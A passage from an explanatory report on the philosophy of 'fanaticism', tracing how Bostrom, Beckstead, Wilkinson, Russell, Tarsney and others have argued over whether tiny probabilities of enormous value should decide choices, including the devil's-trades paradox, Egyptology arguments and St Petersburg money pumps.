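There is better evidence that academics had reached the finite problem first. Russell's *On two arguments for fanaticism* (2023) starts from Bostrom's 2003 *Utilitas* article about the value of a future in which humanity settles the stars. On Bostrom's most conservative estimate, cutting existential risk by one part in 10²⁴ would do more good than directly saving 100,000 lives. He presented this as a conclusion that standard utilitarians should act on. The economists Robert Aumann and Mark Machina had raised the problem even earlier, in 1977 and 1982, in the debate over whether utility must be bounded. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*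 (1984), which Wilkinson cites as a rare defence of fanatical verdicts, also came out more than twenty years before the blog post.

### Beckstead's thesis

The first long treatment of the problem was Beckstead's (2013) doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Beckstead argued that what matters most, in expectation, is the path our descendants take over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. The simplest premises that support this conclusion put no upper limit on how good an outcome can be, so he had to deal with tiny probabilities as a challenge to his own view, and he gave them two chapters.

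He kept Bostrom's word "fanaticism" for the infinite case. In the thesis, it is the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. For the finite case he introduced "recklessness", which he contrasted with "timidity". A reckless person considers both the size of a prize and its probability, and will give up on a long shot given enough evidence against it, whereas a fanatic will give up an infinite prize only if its probability is exactly zero.

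Beckstead then showed that recklessness leads to fanaticism. A reckless person would give up *n* certain years of life for some tiny chance *p* of a much longer but finite life. An endless life is better than that longer life, so they should also give up the *n* years for the same chance *p* of living forever. Since *p* can be arbitrarily small, the reckless person is also a fanatic.

He had no solution. He recommended that people keep using principles they knew to be inconsistent, but "tastefully", following whichever approach gives the more plausible answer in each case. He thought this reasonable because nobody had yet found a consistent set of principles that did better.

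Beckstead belonged to both the academic and online worlds. The philosopher Larry Temkin supervised his thesis, Parfit commented on it, and Bostrom and John Broome gave extensive feedback on early chapters. Beckstead had also been a summer analyst at GiveWell and director of research at Giving What We Can. He had just joined FHI when Muehlhauser interviewed him for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013).

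Beckstead's bibliography lists both of Bostrom's papers but omits the 2007 post, although it includes three blog posts by philosophers and a Wikipedia page. He cites Yudkowsky and Hanson only for formal publications on other subjects, a book chapter on cognitive biases and an article on bioethics. The thesis also omits de Blanc's theorems and credits Karl Menger with the point that any unbounded utility function allows a St Petersburg-like gamble. Four years after Bostrom's footnote, readers following the citations in this thesis, the longest academic work on the subject, could reach the blog only through Bostrom.

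### The debate over neglecting small probabilities

Another group of philosophers came to small probabilities through games with strange expectations. In 2004, three years before Yudkowsky's post, Harris Nover and Alan Hájek published the Pasadena game in *Mind*. As in the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss *n*, the prize is 2ⁿ/n dollars when *n* is odd, and the player has to pay that amount when *n* is even. The expected value is

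1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …

In this order, the terms add up to about 0.69. But in a different order they can add up to any number, and nothing about the game determines which order is correct. Expected utility theory therefore doesn't settle whether to play, even though each possible payment is finite.

Nicholas Smith proposed in *Mind* in 2014 that agents may ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes. In the same volume, Hájek again discussed games whose expected value is infinite or undefined. Yoaav Isaacs replied to Smith in *Mind* in 2016 with *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected*, and Bradley Monton defended a version of Smith's proposal in *Philosophers' Imprint* in 2019. Philosophers now call ignoring very improbable outcomes Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli.

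Smith's concerns were far from those of the forums. According to one of Wilkinson's notes, Smith preferred a version of the proposal that ignores outcomes only in gambles with infinitely many of them. In a gamble with finitely many outcomes, it sets the threshold below the probability of the least likely one. This handles the St Petersburg and Pasadena games but doesn't affect the donor's choice from the start of this report, because the long shot has only two outcomes. Someone could therefore accept Smith's preferred view and still be a fanatic in the modern sense.

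Papers in the 2020s connected the two literatures. Wilkinson was a doctoral student at the Australian National University, where Hájek taught, and thanked Hájek for detailed comments. Smith and Monton first developed their proposal for infinite games, and it then became one of the standard ways to avoid fanaticism.

### The Global Priorities Institute

Much of this later work passed through the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a research centre in Oxford's philosophy faculty. Wilkinson visited in early 2020 and wrote that his article "first took shape" there. GPI issued it as a working paper that September, and *Ethics* published it in January 2022. The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research and an Australian government scheme for research students helped fund the work.

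GPI also helped turn Beckstead's chapter into a journal article. Teruji Thomas, a researcher at the institute, rewrote it with him, and it circulated as a working paper in 2020. *Noûs* published it as *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023). In a talk with the same title, Thomas said that the main ideas were Beckstead's.

The published version corrects an arithmetic error in the thesis. In both, a devil persuades a dying person to make a long series of trades, each for a much longer life at slightly lower odds. In the thesis, each of 10,000 tickets is 0.9999 times as likely to work as the one before, and the last is said to have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of giving 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of life. The chance is actually about 0.37, which is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times. The published version uses 0.999 and 50,000 trades, which brings the chance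 below 1 in 10²¹. It also replaces the thesis's vague references to "sufficiently good" outcomes with exact definitions, and shows that several of the problems arise without expected utility theory.

*Noûs* published Russell's paper the same year. Russell, at the University of Southern California, examined Wilkinson's arguments and those of Beckstead and Thomas. The work received funding from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on reducing catastrophic risks. *The Philosopher's Annual*, a yearly selection of the ten best philosophy articles, included the paper.

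The institute had a stake in the answer. Thomas described longtermism as the main theme of its research and noted that recklessness is especially favourable to longtermism, although longtermism might be true without it. Even so, the institute and its donors did not produce a literature in favour of fanaticism. Thomas spent much of the talk on the problems with recklessness, and Russell found neither of the two arguments for fanaticism persuasive. The donors' money seems to have influenced which question philosophers worked on more than how they answered it.

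Christian Tarsney followed the same path out of Oxford. He gave Oxford's GPI as his affiliation in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. His later article *Against Anti-Fanaticism* appeared in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, and by 2026 he was at the University of Toronto. Oxford's philosophy faculty had closed FHI in April 2024, and GPI had closed in 2025.

Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), a short monograph in Cambridge University Press's Elements series, defends a view between fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. By then the literature was large enough to divide into camps. Tarsney lists Wilkinson, Zachary Goodsell and Kacper Kowalczyk as defenders of fanaticism or something close to it, Temkin and several others as sceptics, and Russell, Beckstead and Thomas as nonpartisan. He attributes the recent interest largely to debates in practical ethics, especially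 over catastrophic risks.

### How the meaning changed

Wilkinson is the main source of the finite definition now in use. He wrote in a note that this use of "fanaticism" seemed to originate with Bostrom and Beckstead, but acknowledged that Beckstead's term "recklessness" was closer to what he meant. His definition has the advantage of applying even if infinite value is impossible.

Other authors noticed that the meaning of "fanaticism" had changed. Russell remarked that the word was Bostrom's, from another context, and "seems to have caught on". Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, warned readers not to confuse the recent meaning with the original one. Beckstead and Thomas kept "recklessness" because "fanaticism" had come to stand for several different conditions. They even dropped "fanaticism" for the infinite case, where Beckstead had used it in 2013.

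| Work | Name for the infinite thesis | Name for the finite thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Infinite Ethics* | fanaticism | none |
| Beckstead, 2013 | fanaticism | recklessness |
| Wilkinson, 2022 | none | fanaticism |
| Beckstead and Thomas, 2023 | infinity obsession | recklessness |
| Russell, 2023 | Pascalian wagers | fanaticism |

The word "fanaticism" has also spread to the debate over moral uncertainty, or how to act when one does not know which moral theory is true. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, discusses a rule that treats rival moral theories the way expected value theory treats rival outcomes. The worry is that a theory one thinks almost certainly false could determine every decision if the stakes it assigns are high enough. Beckstead had also raised this worry in his thesis.

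Wilkinson changed his definition of fanaticism between drafts. In *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing*, the Effective Altruism Forum post that introduced his paper, he defined it as the view that people are "rationally required to choose" the long shot. In the version published in *Ethics*, it meant only that the long shot is better. That is a weaker claim, since someone can think an option is better without thinking that everyone must choose it. Tarsney returned to a requirement of rationality, but applied it to preferences rather than choices.

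### Back to the forums, and who gets the credit

The academic work was soon posted on the websites where much of the discussion had begun. A LessWrong post titled *Nick Beckstead* reproduced the abstract of Beckstead's thesis, with summaries of its chapters. The Effective Altruism Forum hosted the text of Wilkinson's paper as *In defence of fanaticism*, and later a summary of Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*.

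Under Wilkinson's post, a reader asked how someone who accepts fanaticism should respond to Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging. The reply, *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, noted that both cases traditionally involve gains and losses only for oneself. It granted that people might reasonably have bounded utility over their own lives, but denied that this is plausible in moral decisions. It then accepted the moral version of the wager.

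The remark about tradition is true of Bostrom's dialogue but not of Yudkowsky's post, in which the lives of 3↑↑↑↑3 other people are at stake. At least some readers had come to treat the journal version as the standard one, even on a forum with close ties to the old blogs.

In surveying earlier opponents of fanaticism, Wilkinson attributes the mugging to Bostrom. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues the story with a conversation in which Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to allow for mistakes in his own calculations, and its abstract cites Bostrom's 2009 paper for the original. Bostrom thus receives credit for the standard telling of the mugging and for the word "fanaticism", while Beckstead receives credit for the paradox about recklessness and timidity. Bostrom, in turn, credits Yudkowsky in a footnote with naming the mugging.

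The mugger has become less prominent. Wilkinson opens with a choice between bednets and research on positronium, an idea he traces to a 1981 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson. Russell turns to existential risk after opening with a woman who has a cough and must decide whether to risk infecting her grandfather with COVID-19. Kowalczyk begins with another of Bostrom's calculations, from 2013, in which reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one per cent is worth a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. Kowalczyk adds that Bostrom may not endorse this conclusion, and cites the mugging dialogue as a reason for doubt.

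## The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson observed that the few defenders of fanaticism mostly accept it only because expected value theory requires it, and looked for arguments that would still work if that theory were false. Fanaticism is a much weaker claim than expected value theory because it concerns only the choice between a sure thing and a long shot. It also allows for people who strongly dislike risk, as long as some finite prize would be large enough for them to take the long shot. Its defenders derive it from principles that look harmless on their own, so an opponent has to reject at least one of them.

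### Is the intuition against it reliable?

Most people who reject fanaticism do so because it seems absurd. Wilkinson replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. He cites work by Brandon Garrett and colleagues in which jurors were equally likely to convict whether fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being a false positive. In other experiments, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, and subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. People who treat 1% as zero are making a mistake, and their intuitions about a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance may be no more reliable.

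This is a reason to give the intuition less weight, but not to believe the opposite. Kowalczyk explains the intuition more charitably. Suppose a reliable expert says that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, or 1.25 lives in expectation. If that probability could be off by just 1 in 100 quadrillion either way, the expected number of lives saved could be anything from 0.25 to 2.25. So even a convinced fanatic should be unsure whether the donation is better than saving one person for certain.

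Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, so they make too few decisions for a fanatical policy to turn out well. A reader of Yudkowsky's post raised a similar objection. Wilkinson grants that this has some force when only one's own life is at stake. In moral matters, he argues, how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and a policy they all follow can turn out well overall even if it fails for almost all of them. Humans alone are too few for this. If each of the 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived took a million gambles at odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the chance that even one gamble would succeed is about 1 in 10⁸³. Wilkinson's reply requires far more decision-makers, and he thinks it plausible that there are infinitely many.

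### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas present the simplest argument for fanaticism through a story about a dying person and the devil. God gives the person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. The devil then repeats the offer, each time multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

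| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 0.990 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

After 50,000 trades, the person will almost certainly die that night. *Tiny probabilities of great value* points out that they could have stopped trading when they had a better than 99% chance of living ten billion years.

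Expected value theory favours every trade, since each one multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. But the argument needs only the weaker assumption that some finite increase in the payoff would make up for a very slight drop in its probability. If a cautious person wants a million times as many years in return for the extra risk, or 10¹⁰⁰ times as many, the devil can raise his offer.

Given that assumption, each ticket is better than the one before. About 230,000 trades bring the probability below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and more trades can make it arbitrarily low. If betterness is transitive (A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C), the last ticket is better than the first. The same reasoning works for any sure payoff and any final probability, so it leads to fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. A theory that avoids recklessness must therefore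 either reject one of the trades, which makes it timid, or deny transitivity.

The cuts in probability must not shrink too fast. If the devil cut the probability by 10%, then 1%, then 0.1% and so on, it would never fall below 0.89. Wilkinson avoids this by assuming one fixed ratio, such as 0.999, at which a large enough prize always makes the trade worthwhile. Beckstead and Thomas instead let what counts as a slight drop vary with the starting probability, but require that it always cover some range on both sides of any given probability. If the trades seem to approach a probability without ever crossing it, one slight drop can then reach that probability and another can go below it.

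Bounded utility is the most natural way to be timid. Suppose the dying person's utility for x years is x / (x + 1,000). They accept the first six trades, which give them a million years with probability 0.994, and refuse the seventh. They would refuse it even if the devil offered 10¹⁰⁰ years or any other finite number, because a million years has a utility of 0.999001, while a 0.999 chance of any finite number of years has an expected utility below 0.999.

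Beckstead and Thomas doubt that even the value of extra years of life has a ceiling, though someone might reasonably feel that a million years is enough. They think a ceiling is less plausible for other goods, and that a limit on how bad suffering can be is the least plausible of all. A person whose utility had such a limit would rather face a 99.3% chance of 10¹⁰⁰ years of misery than a 99.4% chance of a million years of it, even though later years of misery do not seem to matter less than earlier ones.

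An agent who ignores all probabilities below one in a million, and otherwise goes by expected value, is timid at a different point. This agent makes 13,808 trades, which leave the ticket with only about a one in a million chance of working, and refuses the next one whatever the prize. The cut-off limits how many of the devil's trades the agent accepts, but the agent still ends up far from a 99% chance of ten billion years.

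Denying transitivity makes it possible to endorse every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. The usual objection is that someone with these preferences could pay a small fee for each trade, pay again to get the first ticket back, and end up where they started with less money. Larry Temkin has defended non-transitivity at length, but Wilkinson answers that the best arguments for it assume several kinds of moral value, while the fanaticism problem arises even if there is only one.

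Wilkinson conceded that an opponent may consider timidity a minor drawback, since refusing one of the trades is a little counterintuitive but causes no other obvious trouble. Bottomley and Williamson (2024) side with the opponents in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, a reply that *Ethics* printed in January 2025. Tarsney cites them for the option of denying that a big enough prize always makes up for a slightly greater risk. He thinks the argument still shows that the alternatives to fanaticism are also hard to believe, so an appeal to intuition no longer clearly favours the opponent.

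### Does it matter how much is at stake?

Wilkinson's second argument is meant to show that refusing the trade does cause trouble elsewhere. It relies on a principle he calls Scale Independence. If one option is at least as good as another, that should still be true when all the values in both are multiplied by the same positive number. The principle leaves open how cautious to be. A person may prefer a sure gain of 1 to a 90% chance of 2, or the reverse, but must then make the same choice between a sure 1,000 and a 90% chance of 2,000.

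Violating this principle is reasonable for money, which is worth less to a person the more they have. Wilkinson argues that moral value cannot diminish in this way, at least if it is the total value of all lives. He also points out that such a total has no natural unit or zero, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Someone who is willing to take risks with gains of 1 and 2 but is cautious with gains of 1,000 and 2,000 is relying on a difference in absolute size that has no meaning in their own theory of value.

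If fanaticism is false, then for some sure good and some tiny probability, no prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Wilkinson asks what happens if the sure good gets smaller. If a gamble at the same odds eventually becomes better than the sure good, the ranking depends on scale. Bounded utility has this result. With the function x / (x + 1,000), saving one life for certain scores 0.001 and a 1% chance of saving 1,000 scores 0.005, so the agent gambles. When both numbers of lives are a thousand times larger, the sure thing scores 0.5 and the gamble scores 0.01, so the agent takes the sure thing.

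If instead the long shot never becomes better, however small the sure good is, there must be a sudden jump somewhere between the tiny probability and certainty. For the agent who ignores probabilities below one in a million, the jump is at that cut-off, so a one in a million chance of curing one headache is better than a 0.1% smaller chance of saving any number of lives. Wilkinson shows that every theory of this type has such a jump, between two probabilities that can be as close together as one likes. Nobody can estimate probabilities that precisely, so a person with such a theory would often be unable to tell whether an option was excellent or nearly worthless.

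Fanaticism also implies a jump in value at zero probability, because a prize that is impossible to win is worthless but one with a tiny positive probability may not be. Wilkinson finds this jump less troubling, since the impossible and the barely possible differ in kind. That seems right, but it doesn't much help someone who has to decide whether a mugger's story has a probability of zero or of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

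Scale Independence is the easier premise to reject. Many people would gamble with one life's worth of good but not with a civilisation's, and an opponent of the premise can say that caution should increase with the stakes. They would then have to say at what point the stakes become large. Wilkinson could think of no independent reason for adding a privileged scale to the theory of value, though an opponent might reply that one good human life is a natural enough unit.

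### Asking an Egyptologist

The Egyptology objection began as an argument about population ethics. Jeff McMahan in 1981 and Derek Parfit in 1984 used it against the view that the best world is the one with the highest average wellbeing. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their lives count towards the average. That seems absurd, since nothing we do now can affect the Egyptians. Wilkinson argues, as do Beckstead and Thomas, that anyone who rejects fanaticism faces a similar problem, even if they value total rather than average wellbeing.

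Bounded utility again gives the simplest example. An agent with the function above can either create 1,000 happy lives for certain or take a 1% chance of creating a million. If the world contains nothing else of value, the certain option has the higher expected utility, 0.5 against 0.01. But if a million happy people lived in ancient Egypt, another 1,000 lives would raise the agent's utility by about 0.000001, while a 1% chance of another million would raise its expected utility by about 0.000005. The agent should then gamble. To know which option is better, it therefore has to find out how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt.

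An agent who follows expected value but ignores tiny probabilities avoids this problem, because a fixed number of past lives adds the same amount to every outcome. But uncertainty about the past does cause trouble for such an agent. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* adapts an argument by Beckstead and Thomas that uses a principle called Separability. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another, it remains so when the same unaffected events are added to both, even if the agent is unsure what those events were.

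Suppose there is a 99% chance that a common plant cures a fever. If it does, project X will make a billion happy lives possible, and a million happy Egyptians once lived because of the plant. If it does not, project X will fail and those Egyptians never lived, but project Y will make a million happy lives possible. The table shows happy lives in millions.

| | The plant works (99%) | It does not (1%) |
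|---|---|---|
| Project X | 1,000 | 0 |
| Project Y | 0 | 1 |
| Ancient Egypt | 1 | 0 |
| X plus Egypt | 1,001 | 0 |
| Y plus Egypt | 1 | 1 |

On its own, X is clearly better than Y, since it has a far higher chance of a far larger benefit. Stochastic dominance is enough to establish this. With Egypt included, X gives a 99% chance of 1,001 million lives, and Y gives a certainty of one million. Choosing X over Y is then one of the devil's trades, a vastly larger payoff at slightly lower odds. The agent with bounded utility refuses the trade because X has an expected utility of 0.990 and Y has 0.999, so it prefers Y once it takes the Egyptians into account.

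Other ways of rejecting fanaticism lead to the same kind of reversal with different numbers. An agent who follows any transitive theory that is not fanatical must refuse at least one of the devil's trades, and that trade can always be split into a present choice and an unaffected past, as in the table. For the agent with a cut-off, the two probabilities would be just above and just below one in a million.

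An opponent who rejects Separability has to accept that events nobody can change affect what one should do now. In the table's example, there is some reason to accept this. The Egyptians did well in exactly the case where X succeeds, so choosing Y ensures that the world contains a million happy lives whatever the truth about the plant. Someone who cares about the world as a whole might want that guarantee. It is harder to defend the agent in the previous example, who gambles or plays safe depending on a fixed number of people who lived thousands of years ago.

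### Digging in the Indus Valley

Wilkinson thinks the Indology objection is the most serious. Suppose an opponent of fanaticism wants to keep stochastic dominance and agrees that a fixed amount of past value makes no difference. This opponent holds that saving one life for certain is better than a 1 in 1,000 chance of any prize, however large. The opponent is also very unsure how much value the Indus Valley Civilisation contained between about 3300 and 1300 BCE. Wilkinson represents this uncertainty with a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has far heavier tails than a normal distribution.

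If the curve is wide enough, including the value of the Indus Valley changes the ranking. In this example its width parameter has to be at least 1,000 lives, which is the sure good divided by the probability of the long shot. With a large enough prize, the long shot then stochastically dominates the safe bet. One extra life makes a difference only in the rare cases where the world would otherwise have fallen just short of some level of value. A vast prize lifts the world past that level whenever it arrives, however far short the world would have been. (Tarsney has based a whole account of risk on this effect of background uncertainty.)

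So the opponent has to prefer the long shot. But suppose years of archaeology would reveal exactly how much value the Indus Valley contained. Whatever the archaeologists found, the opponent would then be adding a known number to both options, and would go back to preferring the safe bet. The opponent therefore knows they would prefer the safe bet after the research, but cannot prefer it now.

Opponents of fanaticism can deny that anyone's uncertainty has the required shape. Wilkinson admits that people may know enough about the ancient world to rule out such a wide probability curve. But he adds that a reasonable person will be unsure which curve is correct, and that giving the wide ones some small probability is enough to produce the same effect. Opponents could also accept that one may knowingly hold a preference that further information is certain to reverse. That looks irrational, but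 Russell showed that fanatics can't object to it, because they hold such preferences themselves when they rank St Petersburg-like games above every prize the games can pay, as they must.

Russell found a similar problem with the Egyptology argument, because Separability and stochastic dominance can contradict each other. Wilkinson retells the proof with a coin toss. Option H pays the prize from a St Petersburg game if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and option T does the reverse. The two are equally good. Now suppose a distant galaxy also receives H's payoff, whichever option one chooses. Choosing H gives the world double the prize or nothing, while choosing T guarantees it the prize exactly once.

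| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H here, H in the galaxy | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| T here, H in the galaxy | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

Stochastic dominance implies that T is now better, but Separability implies that the two are still equally good. So if stochastic dominance is true, Separability cannot be true in general, and an argument that uses both without restriction is unsound.

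Defenders can retreat to a narrower version of Separability. The Egyptology table involves only two states of the world, so it needs the principle only for gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the coin-toss proof does not apply to those. Russell agrees that restricted versions of the principles, together with stronger supporting assumptions, still lead to fanaticism, and Wilkinson maintains that a careful version of the Egyptology argument survives. But the original reason for accepting Separability, that unaffected events are irrelevant, did not depend on how many outcomes a gamble has, so someone who accepts the restriction needs a new reason to believe the narrower principle. Russell concludes that every consistent view on the question is very strange.

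### Better chances for everyone

Another group of arguments starts from the people affected instead of the total value of the world. In Kowalczyk's example, a volcano threatens two islands, and the captain of the only rescue boat can head for just one. The boat is certain to reach the small island, where one person lives. It will reach the large island, where four people live, only if the sea is calm, which has a probability of one third.

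Kowalczyk then supposes that the captain has lost the address book and that each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. If the boat goes to the small island, each person has a 1/5 (3/15) chance of being saved. If it heads for the large island, each person has a 4/5 chance of being there and the boat has a 1/3 chance of arriving, so each has a 4/15 chance of being saved. Heading for the large island is better because it gives everyone a better chance. Since it does not matter which people the captain saves, heading there should also be better when the captain has the address book.

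The same reasoning works with any numbers, as long as the large island has enough people. Suppose the boat has a one in a million chance of reaching the large island, where ten million people live. With the address book lost, everyone's chance of survival is about ten times higher if the boat heads for the large island. A person who ignores tiny probabilities when comparing overall outcomes will still send the boat to the small island, which is worse for everyone. Each islander is comparing two chances of the same benefit, survival, so Kowalczyk's argument doesn't require anyone to trade the size of a personal benefit against its probability. It may therefore appeal even to people who think that individuals may ignore small risks to themselves.

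Tarsney gives a related argument that applies to more than rescues, and considers it the most compelling argument for fanaticism, though unsuccessful. Its main premise, Anteriority, is that two options are equally good if every possible person has the same probability of each kind of life, and of never existing, under both.

Suppose that the safe option saves one life, and that creating two happy people would be better. Take four equally likely states of the world and four pairs of possible happy people. The spread-out option creates a different pair in each state. The gathered option creates all four pairs in the first state and nobody in the others.

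| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | one life saved | one life saved | one life saved | one life saved |
| Spread out | A | B | C | D |
| Gathered | A, B, C, D | nobody | nobody | nobody |

The argument then takes three steps:

1. The spread-out option adds two happy people whatever happens. All its outcomes are better than saving one life, so it is better than the safe bet.
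2. Each pair has a one in four chance of existing under both the spread-out and the gathered option, and nobody else's prospects differ. By Anteriority, these two options are equally good.
3. By transitivity, the gathered option is better than the safe bet. It is a one in four chance of eight happy people, and otherwise nothing.

With 10¹⁰⁰ states and as many pairs, the gathered option becomes a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 2 × 10¹⁰⁰ happy people, which is still better than saving one life for certain. If the safe bet is more valuable, each group has to be larger, but the rest of the argument stays the same. Tarsney's full proof adds one more state to handle probabilities that are not neat fractions.

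The argument assumes only that adding enough happy people can make one outcome better than any other given outcome. Two happy lives need not be twice as good as one. The assumption holds on many theories, including some on which each additional life adds much less value than the last. An opponent can reject it by holding that populations of different sizes are never comparable, or that no number of happy lives can make up for certain kinds of suffering. Either claim has large consequences for ethics beyond fanaticism.

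Tarsney rejects Anteriority instead. One reason is that it leads to a contradiction when there are infinitely many states. Suppose the states have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so that each state is as likely as all the later ones combined. For each state, we add a new group of people who have good lives in that state and bad lives in all later ones. If each group is large enough, its good lives outweigh the bad lives of the earlier groups, and the world is certain to be better than it was without any of them. If we swap the good and bad lives, the world is certain to be worse, but every group still has the same chances of a good life, a bad life and no life at all. Anteriority therefore implies that an option that is sure to improve the world is exactly as good as one that is sure to harm it. Kowalczyk's rescue argument has a similar problem in a case with an infinite row of people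 in danger.

As with Separability, a defender can restrict Anteriority to finite cases. Tarsney thinks this misses a deeper mistake. Applying Anteriority requires identifying the same person in different possible worlds, including people who will never exist, and Tarsney doubts there is any fact about who is who that could matter this much morally.

Tarsney also has an example without infinities. A black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity has the resources to build only one of two escape ships. Each ship will work only if a different theory of physics is true, and the two theories are equally likely. If the first theory is true, the universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations, but if the second is true, humans are probably alone. Every individual has the same prospects with either ship, so by Anteriority the choice doesn't matter. Tarsney thinks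 it is reasonable to build the second ship, even at some extra cost, because it will work in the case where the universe would otherwise probably be left without intelligent life.

Someone with this preference treats the second ship as insurance for the universe, just as project Y was insurance for the world in the Egyptian example. A defender of Anteriority has to call the preference irrational, since no individual benefits from it. But a person who holds it cares about the probability that the world as a whole turns out well enough, and can turn down a long shot for the same reason.

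## The case for limiting the weight of tiny probabilities

Opponents of fanaticism have a better argument than an appeal to intuition. A fanatic has to hold that some gambles are better than every prize those gambles could yield, and someone with that preference will sometimes pay to end up worse off. Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs developed this argument in *Infinite Prospects* (2021).

### A gamble better than all its prizes

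For anyone who goes by expected value, the St Petersburg game is such a gamble. Russell shows that fanaticism and stochastic dominance are enough to construct one, even for people who reject expected value:

1. Take any good prize x₁. By fanaticism, there is a prize x₂ so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x₁ for certain.
2. In the same way, there is a prize x₃ such that a 1/8 chance of it is better than x₂ for certain, and so on without end.
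3. Toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and pay xₙ if that happens on toss n. This game gives a 1/8 chance of x₃ and chances of other prizes as well, so it is better than a 1/8 chance of x₃ alone, which is already better than a certain x₂.
4. The same reasoning applies to every other prize, so the game is better than any of them.

*In Defense of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) restates Russell and Isaacs's money pump in dollars, for a fanatic who values money in proportion to its amount. The fanatic owns ticket A, an ordinary St Petersburg game. Ticket B is the same game played with a separate coin, but it pays a dollar more at every stage.

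| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| Ticket A | $2 | $4 | $8 | $16 | … |
| Ticket B | $3 | $5 | $9 | $17 | … |

A seller offers to exchange the fanatic's ticket A for ticket B for a fee of 50 cents. B is still better after the fee, so the fanatic agrees. The seller then tosses B's coin. Suppose it first lands heads on the third toss, so B pays $9. The seller offers to take back the $9 and return ticket A for another $1,000. To the fanatic, A is worth more than any finite sum, so they agree. They end up with the ticket they started with and are $1,000.50 poorer. They would have made the second exchange for any finite fee, whatever B had paid.

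Someone who plans ahead can avoid this by refusing the first exchange, but a different offer will still leave them worse off. Suppose the seller lets them choose one of two free tickets that depend on the same coin. Ticket C pays 2ⁿ + 1 dollars and ticket D pays 2ⁿ + 2, but anyone who takes D may exchange its winnings for a fresh ticket A after the toss. A fanatic knows that they would make this exchange, so choosing D amounts to choosing A, and they take C because it is better than A. Yet if they had taken D and kept the winnings, they would have had a dollar more however the coin landed.

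Russell traces the problem to the value of information. The fanatic prefers B to A before the toss but will prefer A afterward, whatever the result. Suppose they could wait for the result and take B only if it turns out to be at least as good as A. This policy uses more information than choosing blindly, so it should be at least as good as taking B outright. But a fanatic who followed it would always keep A, which they consider worse than B before the toss.

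Fanatics also face the conflict between stochastic dominance and Separability described in the previous section. Zachary Goodsell brought it into population ethics by applying a 2009 theorem of Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane. The conflict affects anyone who thinks that enough extra lives in one place can make up for losses in another, not only fanatics. But Russell reports that anyone who keeps both principles, along with a few further assumptions, has to reject fanaticism.

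### How fanatics can answer

A fanatic might say nobody could honour a St Petersburg ticket, but Russell thinks people's uncertainty about the universe already covers infinitely many possibilities. The argument is also about whether the fanatic's preferences make sense, which doesn't depend on whether a seller exists.

Another answer is what the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice, in which the agent picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it. A resolute fanatic takes ticket D and keeps the winnings. But after the toss they will prefer ticket A, and it is hard to see why an earlier plan should override a preference they now hold on good grounds. Opponents of fanaticism can also use resolute choice to escape the money pumps they face.

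Fanatics can instead accept that rational people will sometimes end up with dominated options when infinitely many outcomes are possible. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, notes that Goodsell constructed a consistent decision theory with unbounded utility. The theory keeps many core principles of expected utility theory but gives up a version of the independence axiom that covers infinitely many outcomes. So fanatics can be consistent, though they remain vulnerable to the money pump.

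*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) responds to a different reason for bounding utility. On the standard account, the St Petersburg game, a version with doubled prizes, and a 50% chance of playing the original all have infinite expected value, so expected value can't rank them. Many decision theorists conclude that utility must be bounded. Ord considers this a serious drawback because a bound changes how people should value things even in finite cases.

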